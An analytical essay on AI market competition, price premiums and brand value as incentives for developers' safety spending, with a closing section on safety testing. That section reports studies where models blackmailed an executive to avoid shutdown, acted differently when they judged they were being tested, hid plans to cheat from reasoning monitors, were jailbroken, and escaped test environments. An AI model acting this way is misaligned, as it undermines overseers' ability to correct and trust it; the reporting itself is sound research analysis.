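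Some buyers paid more for a model that did worse on tests. Qwen 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 got far more use. Across all models with data for July 2025, Nagle and Yue estimate that an open-weight model got 63% to 88% less use than a comparable closed one. When they allowed test scores to matter differently for open and closed models, the estimated difference stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. They don't claim that openness itself caused the difference.

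They also calculated what would happen if every buyer of a closed model switched to an open-weight model that was cheaper and scored better on the tests, wherever one existed. Average prices would fall by about 70%, and buyers across the whole market would save $24.8 billion in 2025. This estimate is very uncertain, because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market and its customers are unusually willing to shop around. Tests and prices also leave out much of what a buyer might want, so the $24.8 billion is better understood as an estimate of what buyers paid for everything else than simply as money wasted, although part of it went on outdated closed models that had cheaper and better closed replacements.

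Demirer and colleagues also used OpenRouter, and added data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. By their count, open-weight models ended 2025 with 25% of OpenRouter's tokens. They put the share at 45% for August in one passage, but write in their introduction that it stayed below 30% throughout. The top of Nagle and Yue's range is also 30%.

This changed in 2026. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, gives figures for Vercel, which, like OpenRouter, runs a gateway to many models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* gives a more recent figure for OpenRouter.

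| Platform and date | Open-weight share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter, December 2025 | 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| OpenRouter, 2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
| Vercel, December 2025 | 7% | Infostart |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | Infostart |

Customers of OpenRouter and Vercel can switch models with little effort, so these shares are probably well above those in the rest of the market. Tunguz notes that open-weight models still handle only a fraction of all inference. But the shift extends beyond small software firms. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open-weight models and aims for 70% within a year.

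Open-weight models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. If open-weight tokens still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, 56% of tokens would be only about 17% of spending. Some of the new use may be work that nobody would have paid a closed developer to do. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast during this shift.

### Capability, switching costs, habit and brand

Differentiation is whatever makes buyers prefer one developer's model to a similar, cheaper one. The kind of differentiation a developer has matters for its safety spending, because a lead in capability lasts only until the next release. A good reputation can last longer, but a developer can lose it through its own conduct.

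Capability probably explains much of the 2025 gap. Test scores miss part of what makes a model useful, especially on long tasks where a small early mistake ruins everything after it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. If loyalty had been the main reason buyers stayed with closed models, they shouldn't have switched so fast when open-weight models improved.

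Easier switching between models could also explain the same shift. Companies adjust their instructions and software to the quirks of one model, and redoing that work takes time. New tools automatically send each task to the cheapest model that can handle it. Executives who use these tools say they can cut the cost of some work by as much as 95%, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal report. One startup moved 90% of its work away from Claude and Google's Gemini. The tools and the better models arrived at about the same time, so the usage figures can't show how much each contributed.

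Buyers seem less likely to stick with a model out of habit than one might expect. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. But buyers often switch to another model from the same developer. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of its users came from older Sonnets and few from other developers. That could be loyalty, or Anthropic's models may have suited programmers, who made up much of the demand.

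Brand is the hardest of the four to isolate. Nagle and Yue cite the old saying that no one ever got fired for buying IBM, and suggest that managers now feel the same way about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Buying from an established developer also gives customers a company they can sue. One way to hold capability constant is to compare hosts that sell the same open-weight model. Their prices vary a lot, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price by 10%, use of the model through that host rises by only slightly more than 10%. If price were all that mattered, nearly everyone would go to the cheapest host. But hosts differ in speed and reliability as well as reputation, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of brand alone.

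Companies may also choose open-weight models because they trust them more. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, built its own chat system on open-weight models and never puts customers' data into closed models run by other companies. Because it runs the models itself, it can be sure where the data goes, and a closed developer's promises can't fully match that assurance.

### Two predictions about safety

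One prediction is that cheap substitutes will remove the surplus that pays for safety. This would require most buyers to find the substitutes good enough for most of their work, and closed developers' prices to fall faster than their costs. The prediction also depends on developers paying for safety because they can afford to, since a legal requirement would apply at any profit margin. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, Matt Rogers, the head of a company that buys AI, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

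The surplus has lasted so far. Anthropic's gross margin was high in the first half of 2026, even though open-weight models were already spreading quickly. Interconnects predicts that the leading closed developers will end up as an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, alongside a larger open-weight economy in which many firms share the revenue. If that is right, the pressure will be greatest on the hosts and on closed developers just behind the leaders.

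The opposite prediction is that substitutes will push developers to compete on trust. Once a cheap model can do the work, a closed developer needs another reason for people to pay more, and a record of safe models could be one. This works only if buyers can tell which models are safer and will pay more for them. They also have to pay enough extra that a developer caught skimping on safety would lose more than it saved. And buyers have to reward safety that protects other people as well as themselves. A bank will pay to keep its records confidential, but it gains almost nothing when a developer makes a model less useful to someone building a weapon.

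### The case of generic injectable drugs

Generic injectable drugs show what can happen when buyers choose on price and can't see quality. Woodcock and Wosinska (2013), in *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages*, linked American shortages of these drugs to low prices and hidden differences in quality, which together led manufacturers to invest too little. A hospital can't tell from a vial how well the manufacturer maintains its equipment. The regulator has approved all the versions as equivalent, so the hospital buys the cheapest, and a manufacturer that spends more on its plant can't charge more for its drugs. When a neglected production line fails, few other factories can replace the lost supply, and patients go without the drug.

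Later research supports parts of this account. *Predictors of shortages of opioid analgesics in the US* found that manufacturers had discontinued two-thirds of the opioid products listed with the American regulator. Three companies accounted for more than four in five of the injectable opioids in the most tightly controlled group of drugs that can still be prescribed. The study says that relatively low prices gave manufacturers less reason to stay in the market, and that few companies can make sterile injectables at all. Shortages have also persisted: *A challenge for healthcare but just another opportunity for illegitimate online sellers* reports that new American shortages fell from 257 in 2011 to 136 in 2015, but the total, including ongoing ones, hardly changed, from 441 to 427.

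Europe is harder to fit into this explanation. *National and transnational drug shortages* compared public registers and found that injectables made up a smaller share of shortages in Finland and other European countries than in the United States. *A Qualitative Approach to a Better Understanding of the Problems* cites a study of seven European countries in which generics didn't outnumber branded drugs among the shortages, although flaws in how those countries report shortages may account for that. European buyers also push prices down, for example through tenders, so low prices alone may not explain the American pattern. The comparison of registers didn't include prices, so it can't settle the question. The review *Drug Shortage* lists many other causes, including missing raw materials and sudden jumps in demand.

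The injectable market is more like the market for hosting open-weight models than the business of OpenAI or Anthropic. Many hosts sell the same product at close to cost, and customers can't easily see how a host runs it. Demirer and colleagues point out that a host can serve a slightly different version of a model, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely to save computing power. A customer might eventually notice worse answers, but would be much less likely to notice that the host had stopped screening other customers' requests for help with weapons. The evidence from injectables suggests that hosts that compete on price will spend too little on safeguards unless someone makes them spend more.

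A closed frontier developer can set itself apart from cheaper substitutes by releasing a better model, whereas makers of a generic drug, whose formula is fixed, can compete on little except price. Buyers can see for themselves that a model is better, but they mostly have to trust that it is safe. Cheap substitutes therefore give the developer a strong reason to spend its surplus on capability. Its safety budget could come under pressure while its margins are still high, because it has to finish the next model before open-weight developers match the current one.

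## When a valuable brand gives a developer reason to pay for safety

A developer that cares only about profit still has a reason to pay for safety if its customers would leave after learning it had cut corners. A company that earns more from its name has more to lose when customers stop trusting it. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the company also counts Amodei's reputation among its risks.

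### The premium as a deposit

The economists Klein and Leffler studied this incentive in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They imagined a market in which courts don't enforce promises, sellers don't value honesty, and buyers can't check quality until they have paid. If the price only just covers the cost of good quality, a seller gains nothing by supplying it but can make a quick profit by supplying something worse at the same price. Buyers who understand this won't believe any promise of quality, so nobody sells the better product even though people want it.

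A higher price can solve the problem. A seller that earns a premium on every sale loses that income if customers discover it has cheated and go elsewhere. Klein and Leffler describe the premium as "protection money" that buyers pay so that the seller will keep its word. The seller stays honest as long as the future premiums it expects are worth more to it today than the gain from cheating.

High prices attract new sellers, who can't win customers by charging less because buyers would take a low price as a sign of bad quality. They compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless if they lost their reputation, such as a logo or an expensive sign. This spending uses up the extra profit, but sellers still have a reason not to cheat, because a seller that cheats can't get the money back. It also shows buyers how much the seller has to lose. Klein and Leffler therefore think heavy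 advertising can be a sign of good quality even if the ads contain no information about the product.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium repays a firm for building its reputation. A new firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until it has proved itself, and the premium later makes up the loss.

### How large the premium has to be

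As a simplified example, suppose a developer has promised a safeguard that costs D on every $100 of yearly sales, and earns a price premium of m on the same sales. The interest rate is r. If the developer secretly drops the safeguard, there is a probability q each year that customers find out and all leave for good.

A developer that keeps its promise earns m this year and every year after. Since a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today:

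value of honest supply = m + m/(1 + r) + m/(1 + r)² + … = m(1 + r)/r

A developer that drops the safeguard earns m + D this year. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and it starts the next year in the same position. If V is the value of cheating until customers find out, then:

V = (m + D) + (1 − q)V/(1 + r)

V = (m + D)(1 + r)/(r + q)

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when:

m(1 + r)/r ≥ (m + D)(1 + r)/(r + q)

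m(r + q) ≥ r(m + D)

mq ≥ rD

**m ≥ (r / q) × D**

Shapiro derived the same result differently in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). His basic premium is the interest rate times the extra cost of high quality. To account for buyers who may not observe the true quality, he divides the interest rate by the chance that they do.

For a developer with a gross margin of 40%, a classifier that takes 5% of inference costs comes to $3 per $100 of sales. If the interest rate is 10% and the chance of detection is 50%, the developer needs a premium of only $0.60 to keep the classifier, because keeping it and secretly dropping it are then both worth $6.60. If the chance of detection falls to 1%, keeping it at the same premium is still worth $6.60 but secretly dropping it is worth $36, and the developer would need a premium of $30 to keep it.

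| Detection chance per year | Premium needed for a $3 safeguard | Premium needed for a 15-cent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.30 | 1.5 cents |
| 50% | $0.60 | 3 cents |
| 10% | $3.00 | 15 cents |
| 1% | $30.00 | $1.50 |

The 15 cents is roughly what Anthropic's newest classifier system would cost per $100 of sales at a gross margin of 85%. Making a safeguard 20 times cheaper helps as much as making a cut to it 20 times easier to detect. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and fines and assumes that a cheating developer sells no more than an honest one. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm can expand its sales, which makes cheating more tempting.

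Anthropic's premium depends on which costs are subtracted from its sales. Based on its gross margin in the first half of 2026, the premium would be $85 per $100 of sales. But if its customers left, Anthropic would no longer have to train future models for them, so its adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter may be a better guide. A developer would keep a $3 safeguard if the chance of detection was at least 0.35% a year with a premium of $85, or at least 2.7% with a premium of $11. Anthropic's actual premium may lie between the two, because it would still owe most of its computing commitments after losing its customers, though it might be able to resell some of the capacity while chips are scarce.

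A company that hosts open-weight models has less reason to pay for safety, because rivals selling the same model keep its price close to cost. If it earns a premium of $1 on $100 of sales, it will keep a $3 safeguard only if the chance of being caught without it is at least 30%.

Shapiro also found that a legal minimum standard makes reputation work better. D is the gap between what the developer promised and the least it can get away with. If a law required $2 worth of the $3 safeguard, a developer that obeyed the law could save only $1 by breaking its promise. With a 1% chance of detection, the premium needed would fall from $30 to $10.

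### Whether buyers can tell

The deposit is only at risk if buyers eventually learn the truth. They learn whether a wine is good by drinking it, which makes wine an experience good. Some goods are impossible to judge even after use. Darby and Karni (1973) named these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011).

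Car repair is a common example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn out, so a driver whose brake shoes were replaced too early never learns that the repair was unnecessary. Bad results can mislead buyers too. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was healthy at the last checkup, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something.

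Customers can't easily judge much of the safety work on AI models, even after using them. A customer who has had a year of good service can't tell whether the developer tested the model for knowledge of biological weapons. If a criminal does get dangerous help from the model, that doesn't prove the developer cut safety work, since attackers sometimes get past good safeguards. In 1980, Shapiro named "safety features" as something buyers find hard to detect even after purchase.

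The developer may not know how safe its model is either. The New Republic reports that Anthropic told investors that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", and that the effects of regular use on mental health are "not yet fully understood". A developer that cuts its own research therefore makes it less likely that anyone will find what it missed. The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but the developer partly controls it.

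*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* shows that markets for credence goods can still work honestly when buyers can't observe quality, as long as they can infer from prices and market shares that the seller wouldn't gain by cheating. A customer who knew that a developer earned a large premium and that its safeguard cost 15 cents might reasonably trust the developer to keep the safeguard. But the customer would also need to know roughly how likely outsiders are to catch a developer that cheats, for example by skipping a weapons test, and prices don't reveal that. Auditors with access to the developer's records could make detection more likely. MacLeod reviewed research on contracts that don't cover every situation and found that how well repeat purchases enforce a promise depends heavily on the type of good, and that better law can often improve the outcome.

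The incentive is weaker when buyers are slow to discover poor quality. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that a seller that sets its quality once and for all will choose a lower level than it would if buyers were fully informed, because a good reputation rewards quality only after a delay. AI models go out of date so quickly that this delay could be longer than a model's commercial life. If news of a skipped test came out after a year, most customers would already have moved to a newer model, and the developer could claim to have fixed the problem.

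### Who gets the blame

Customers must also know which developer to leave. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell firms apart, a firm that sells low-quality products costs the whole industry future sales but bears only part of the loss. Quality then falls across the industry. The victim of a cyberattack may not know which model the attackers used, and bank directors who read about the attack may become nervous about AI agents in general.

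The formula can include this. Suppose that when a cut comes to light, the developer loses only a share s of its premium and then goes back to keeping its promise. The condition becomes:

m ≥ rD / (q × s)

If customers spread the blame equally over five similar developers, the developer at fault might lose only a fifth of its premium. At a detection chance of 50%, it would need a premium of $3 instead of $0.60 to keep the $3 safeguard. The other four would also lose a fifth of their premiums, even though they had kept their safeguards.

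Business customers, though, sign contracts with a particular, named developer. If they react to a scandal by switching to rivals, those rivals have a reason to publicize who was responsible. Klein and Leffler's point about shared blame is theoretical, and they didn't measure how often it happens. For AI, whether blame is shared probably depends on the incident. If an agent deletes a customer's files, there is little doubt about whose model it was, but a virus built with several models might never be traced to any of them.

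Sometimes outsiders learn which model was misused only because its developer tells them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic described the hackers as sponsored by the Chinese state, and NDTV Profit reports that a few of the intrusions succeeded. A developer that didn't look for such misuse might have had nothing to report and no bad publicity. Concern for its brand can therefore lead a developer to monitor less, unless customers give it enough credit for detecting attacks and disclosing them.

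### How long the developer expects to keep selling

A valuable brand deters a firm from cheating only while the firm has future sales to lose. Klein and Leffler show what happens if everybody knows the year in which a firm will close. In its last year the firm has no future sales to protect, so it cheats, and buyers who expect this refuse to pay a premium that year. The firm then has no premium to lose by cheating the year before, so it would cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the brand never gives the firm a reason to be honest.

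They add that this need not happen if buyers know the firm will close eventually but can't name a date by which it will be gone. Some buyers will deal with a firm in its last year and get less than they paid for, but paying for quality can still be worthwhile on average. The developer treats future income as less certain, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

If a developer expects its sales to grow by 5% a year, it has more future income to lose, and the premium it needs at a 50% chance of detection falls from $0.60 to about $0.29. This should make fast-growing AI companies careful with their reputations. But a company that urgently needs cash gives less weight to later years, so its brand does less to protect safety spending. If it discounts future income as though the interest rate were 50%, it needs a premium of $3 to keep the same safeguard.

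### Harm to people who aren't customers

Even certain discovery gives a developer little reason to pay for safety if the people harmed were never going to buy its product. Anthropic told investors that its models could gain access to third parties' systems and that criminals could use them to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims who aren't customers can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Customers could leave on the victims' behalf, but they may be satisfied with the product. If discovery costs the developer only a tenth of its premium, the premium needed to justify paying for safety at a 50% chance of detection rises from $0.60 to $6.

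The deterrent effect of a deposit is also limited. If a developer earns a premium of $11 a year on $100 of sales and the interest rate is 10%, its future premiums are worth $110 today. That is the most it can lose through its reputation, whether the harm to outsiders is $1,000 or $1 million. A brand therefore gives a developer no more reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent a smaller disaster that would also drive away all its customers.

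Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus gives little attention to the risks for everyone else. This is partly because a prospectus exists to warn investors. But there is a real gap between the risks to investors and the risks to everyone else, because harm to outsiders affects a company's earnings only if someone makes the company pay for it.

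Customers might stop buying from a developer whose AI harms other people, either out of conscience or to avoid being associated with a scandal. Some of the victims may also be potential customers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests with those of people "materially affected by our conduct". That duty applies whether or not anyone is willing to buy from Anthropic.

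### Three cases

Suppose a shop uses a developer's model to answer questions on its website, and the model starts insulting customers. They complain within days. The shop knows whose model it is using, suffers the harm itself and can switch to another developer. If the insults are practically certain to be discovered within a month, a developer needs a premium of less than 3 cents on $100 of sales to keep a $3 safeguard against them. Its brand gives it ample reason to prevent the insults, although they are unlikely to do anyone serious harm.

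Suppose a model gives useful help to an attacker in one conversation out of every million. If the developer handles ten million conversations a day, the model helps ten attackers a day. The attackers won't complain, and a customer who reads 1,000 random conversations has only a 0.1% chance of seeing one in which the model helps an attacker. The customer would have to read about three million for a 95% chance. Professional testers would do much better because they try to provoke dangerous answers, but a customer has little reason to hire them for this.

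Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone traces an attack to missing safeguards, and that the developer would then lose a tenth of its premium. To justify a safeguard that costs $3 per $100 of sales, the developer would need a premium of $300 on those sales, which is impossible because the premium is part of the price. A 15-cent safeguard would require a premium of $15, which a developer with high margins might earn. Protection against rare attackers can therefore survive commercial pressure if it is very cheap, but the brand alone won't justify an expensive version.

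The aftermath of the Claude Code attacks doesn't suggest that customers punish this kind of harm severely. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. This is weak evidence, because revenue might have grown even faster without the attacks. Anthropic had also caught the hackers, which may even have reassured customers, rather than been exposed for dropping a safeguard.

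The third case is a developer that expects AI to transform the economy within three years. Anthropic told investors that its AI could "transform every sector of the global economy", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. A developer might expect that afterwards it will either be out of business or be so far ahead that customers have no alternative, so its present reputation would no longer matter. If everyone agreed on the date of the change, the incentive to protect that reputation could disappear even before then, as it does for a firm that is about to close. If the developer instead thought the change had a one-in-three chance of happening each year, the premium needed to keep a $3 safeguard would rise from $0.60 to $3.90 at a 50% chance of detection, and from $30 to $195 at a 1% chance.

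The same expectations could also make a reputation more valuable. A developer that expects enormous sales after the change has more to lose if customers stop trusting it beforehand, provided that they will still have a choice of developers and will remember what it did. But if the first developer to get there takes most of the market, a developer could lose more by delaying a month for safety testing than by damaging its reputation. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety when it wrote for investors. A company about to sell shares has reason to sound like an ordinary business, so its tone is weak evidence of what it would do in a close race.

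A valuable brand gives a developer more reason to prevent frequent, visible failures that harm its customers than rare ones that harm outsiders. A developer guided only by its reputation will therefore spend its safety budget on making its chatbot polite before it pays for expensive protection against a rare attacker, even if the attacker could do far more damage.

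## What brand value measures and what it misses about a model's safety

Brand value is an estimate, in money, of the extra earnings that a name brings its owner. Consultancies publish such estimates every year, and their rankings now include OpenAI and Anthropic. The consultancies work from revenue, profits and surveys and don't test models, so a high figure doesn't prove that people trust a developer or that they have good reason to. The consultancies also disagree widely about what the names of AI developers are worth.

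### Putting a price on a name

Brand Finance, a consultancy in London, values a brand by estimating the royalties that a company would have to pay to use its own name if somebody else owned it. According to Brand Finance's *AI at full tilt* (2026), analysts first score the brand's strength out of 100, based on marketing investment, the views of customers and others, and business performance. They then use licensing agreements in the same industry to find the usual range of royalty rates. The top of the range is high for luxury goods and lower in mining or oil, where buyers care less about the name. If the range is 0% to 5% and the brand scores 80, the royalty rate is 4%. Brand Finance applies this rate to the company's forecast revenue, deducts tax and calculates what the future payments are worth today.

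Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 a year and a royalty rate of 5%. Owning its name saves it $5 a year, or $3.75 after tax at 25%. If revenue never grows and the discount rate (the yearly rate used to convert future money into today's) is 10%, then:

brand value = $100 × 5% × (1 − 25%) / 10% = **$37.50**

The revenue forecast matters as much as the royalty rate. If revenue grows by 5% a year forever, the divisor falls from 10% to 5% and the same brand is worth $75. Profit doesn't enter the calculation, so a developer that loses money on every sale can still own a valuable brand.

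The $37.50 is also a poor measure of the deposit that keeps a developer honest. Before tax, the royalties are worth $50 today, less than half the $110 that a premium of $11 a year would be worth. The full premium is the better measure because customers who leave stop paying for the model's better quality as well as for its brand.

Interbrand, another consultancy, estimates how much of a company's earnings depend on its name. Its analysts assess the brand's role in purchase decisions and its strength, meaning its ability to sustain demand (Interbrand, 2023). A strong brand makes future earnings less risky. Suppose a company makes $20 a year in economic profit, which is what remains after paying for its capital. If the name accounts for 30% of customers' reasons to buy, $6 of that profit is attributed to the brand. With no growth, $6 a year is worth $60 at a discount rate of 10%, and $75 if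 a stronger brand justifies a rate of 8%.

Kantar, a market research company, combines earnings with surveys in its BrandZ ranking. It takes the part of a company's financial value that comes from intangible brand assets and estimates how much of that is due to people's attitudes to the brand: whether they want to buy it now, whether they would pay extra for it, and whether demand is likely to grow. If that financial value is $500 and the surveys attribute 20% of it to these attitudes, Kantar values the brand at $100. Kantar's *Most Valuable Global Brands 2026* (2026) reports more than 4.6 million interviews for the surveys, across 54 markets.

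Economists can also estimate a price premium directly from sales data. They compare similar products and attribute to the brand name any price difference that the products' features don't explain. In a 2003 paper on the "revenue premium", Ailawadi, Lehmann and Neslin also accounted for sales volume by comparing a branded product's revenue with that of a store's own version. If the branded product brings in $5,000 and the store's version $2,400, the revenue premium is $2,600.

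This approach starts from what buyers actually paid, but it requires products that differ only in name. Such products are hard to find in AI, as Nagle and Yue's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Qwen 235B shows. Buyers paid $1.82 more per million input tokens for GPT-4.1, but an economist would have to subtract whatever they paid for compatibility with their software or for a seller they could sue before counting any of the rest as the value of the brand.

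### What AI brands are worth

The published figures for AI brands differ by much more than the figures for older companies.

| Brand | Brand Finance, January 2026 | Kantar BrandZ, 2026 | Kantar's figure divided by Brand Finance's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Brand Finance) or ChatGPT (Kantar) | $14.1 billion | $167.7 billion | 11.9 |
| Claude | No separate figure | $96.6 billion | – |
| Nvidia | $184.3 billion | $814.9 billion | 4.4 |
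| Google | $433.1 billion | $1,484.9 billion | 3.4 |
| Apple | $607.6 billion | $1,380.3 billion | 2.3 |
| Microsoft | $565.3 billion | $1,111.8 billion | 2.0 |

Money.bg's *Короната на Apple падна*, a Bulgarian news report on the ranking, gives the figure for ChatGPT, and Guerrieria's *Revealed* (2026) gives the one for Claude. ChatGPT ranked 15th in the world and Claude 27th. Brand Finance ranked OpenAI 178th.

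Part of the gap exists because Brand Finance values the OpenAI name and Kantar values the ChatGPT name. Many people who use ChatGPT every day may hardly think about OpenAI. But Kantar's figures for Nvidia, Google, Apple and Microsoft are also roughly two to four times Brand Finance's, so the difference in names can't explain the whole gap.

Anthropic is harder to compare. Brand Finance's *Global 500 2026* (2026) did not include it among the 393 brands worth about $6.6 billion or more. This may only mean that Brand Finance had not valued it yet, since *Top 100 technology brands valued at USD3.7 trillion in 2026* (2026), also from Brand Finance, announced a first valuation of Anthropic in February but gave no figure. Both rankings came out months before Anthropic's accounts became public, and Brand Finance says it makes assumptions where public data is lacking.

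Interbrand's *Best Global Brands* ranking of October 28, 2026 had four named newcomers, none of which develops frontier models: Zurich, Hitachi, GE Healthcare and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The entry rules may help explain this. A brand must earn at least 30% of its revenue outside its home region, have enough public financial data, and belong to a business expected to earn an economic profit in the long run. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. A brand can therefore fail to qualify because of its owner's finances, whatever people think of its products.

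The rankings' totals also differ. Interbrand (2026) values its top 100 brands at $3.87 trillion, compared with $13.1 trillion for Kantar's top 100. The gap is too large for differences in which companies are listed to explain much of it. Growth estimates differ too. Google's brand grew by 5% according to Brand Finance and by 57% according to Kantar.

The same brand value can also result from very different assumptions about how much a name matters. Under the simple royalty formula, with the same tax and discount rate, OpenAI's brand would be worth $14.1 billion if the royalty rate were about 14% and revenue stayed at the 2025 level. A rate of about 7% would give the same value if revenue grew by 5% a year. Brand Finance uses a more detailed forecast, but somebody who sees only the $14.1 billion can't tell how much of it reflects customers' attachment to the name and how much reflects expected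 sales.

Rapid growth makes this worse. ChatGPT entered Kantar's ranking at about $44 billion (Morris, 2025), and its value rose 285% over the next year. According to Guerrieria, the only top-100 brand ever to rise more in a year was BlackBerry, which gained 390% in 2008. BlackBerry later lost almost all of its phone market to the iPhone and Android.

### Properties that bear on serious harm

A safety-relevant property is a fact about how a model behaves, or can be made to behave, that affects the risk of serious harm. Four matter especially for the models developers were selling in 2026: how often a model takes harmful actions nobody asked for, how well it resists misuse, whether people can monitor its reasoning, and how securely the developer contains it.

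Testers measure how often a model takes harmful actions unprompted by giving it a job in a simulated workplace, with tools such as email or a command line, and an opportunity to do harm. They run the simulation many times and count the runs in which the model takes a harmful action. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many of the models, including Anthropic's own, often tried to blackmail him.

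The same study shows why such rates are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, but 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. A low rate might therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it has recognised the test. A high rate can mislead too, because the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and real offices rarely limit a model's options like this.

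Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic was running 30,000 agents at a time in August 2026, and at that scale a rate of 1% per run would mean 300 misbehaving agents. The calculation assumes that the test resembles the agents' real work.

Safeguard classifiers are meant to improve a model's resistance to misuse. Testers measure this resistance by trying to get help with weapons or cyberattacks, using their own tricks or prompts generated by another model. They report the share of attempts that succeed, or how long skilled attackers take to find a trick that works across many questions. They also need to test what information the model can provide, since a jailbreak matters more when the answer would actually help someone build a weapon.

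A success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's first classifiers reduced the rate to 4.4%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may repeat a trick that never works or learn from each failure, and a developer may close the account long before the fiftieth try. The test measures how often particular attackers succeed in a particular amount of time, and more skilled attackers could do better.

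Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a person or a second model can read those steps and may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. This works only if the written steps reflect what leads to the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

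The results may be less worrying than they look. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but a complicated attack may require it to work through the steps in text. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, also from 2025, Emmons and colleagues found that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. But training can make written reasoning less revealing. Researchers at OpenAI reported the same year that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to leave out the plans and kept cheating.

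Containment covers whether a model can get out of the environment where it is supposed to work and whether outsiders can steal its trained parameters, so it depends on the developer's computer systems as well as on the model. Testers can place a model in a closed environment with a known weakness and see whether it escapes, or a developer can hire professional hackers to attack its network. Neither test rules out a weakness that nobody has thought of. The four Anthropic models that got into outsiders' systems did so because another company had set up the testing environment incorrectly, and a perfect result in a correctly built environment wouldn't have revealed that mistake.

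### Comparing the two kinds of measure

Brand value is an amount of money, while safety tests usually produce rates or times, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Converting a 4.4% jailbreak rate into dollars would require knowing how many people will attack the model, what they will try to do and how much damage they would cause, and nobody has good figures for these.

The two measures also describe different things. Brand Finance defines a brand as names, logos and other signs that create associations in people's minds. These associations can spread across everything a developer sells, even though its products differ. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A test of what the model knows about pathogens would apply to both, but a test of how easily an attacker can obtain that knowledge would need to be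 run on each separately. Both products carry the name Claude, so a buyer can't use a single value for that name to distinguish them.

Models under one brand can also behave differently. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unrequested harmful actions much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulated test. OpenAI's brand value can't reflect this difference, and a customer who trusts one model because the other behaved well may be making a mistake.

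Brand value measures only what the brand's owner gains or loses, so harm to outsiders lowers it only if it costs the developer money. Safety testers count an attack no matter who it harms, but they seldom add up the victims' losses. A test result therefore usually shows how likely a harmful act is rather than how much harm it would do.

A small risk of disaster barely lowers a brand's value, even if the disaster would destroy the brand. In the royalty example, a 0.1% yearly chance that the name becomes worthless has about the same effect as raising the discount rate from 10% to 10.1%, which lowers the brand's value by about 1%, from $37.50 to $37.13. Safety tests can miss rare events too, because an ordinary sample may not contain any. But testers can look for them deliberately, such as by having experts work for weeks on the few requests that would do the most damage. A consultancy that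 surveys customers has no similar way to find a problem that customers haven't experienced.

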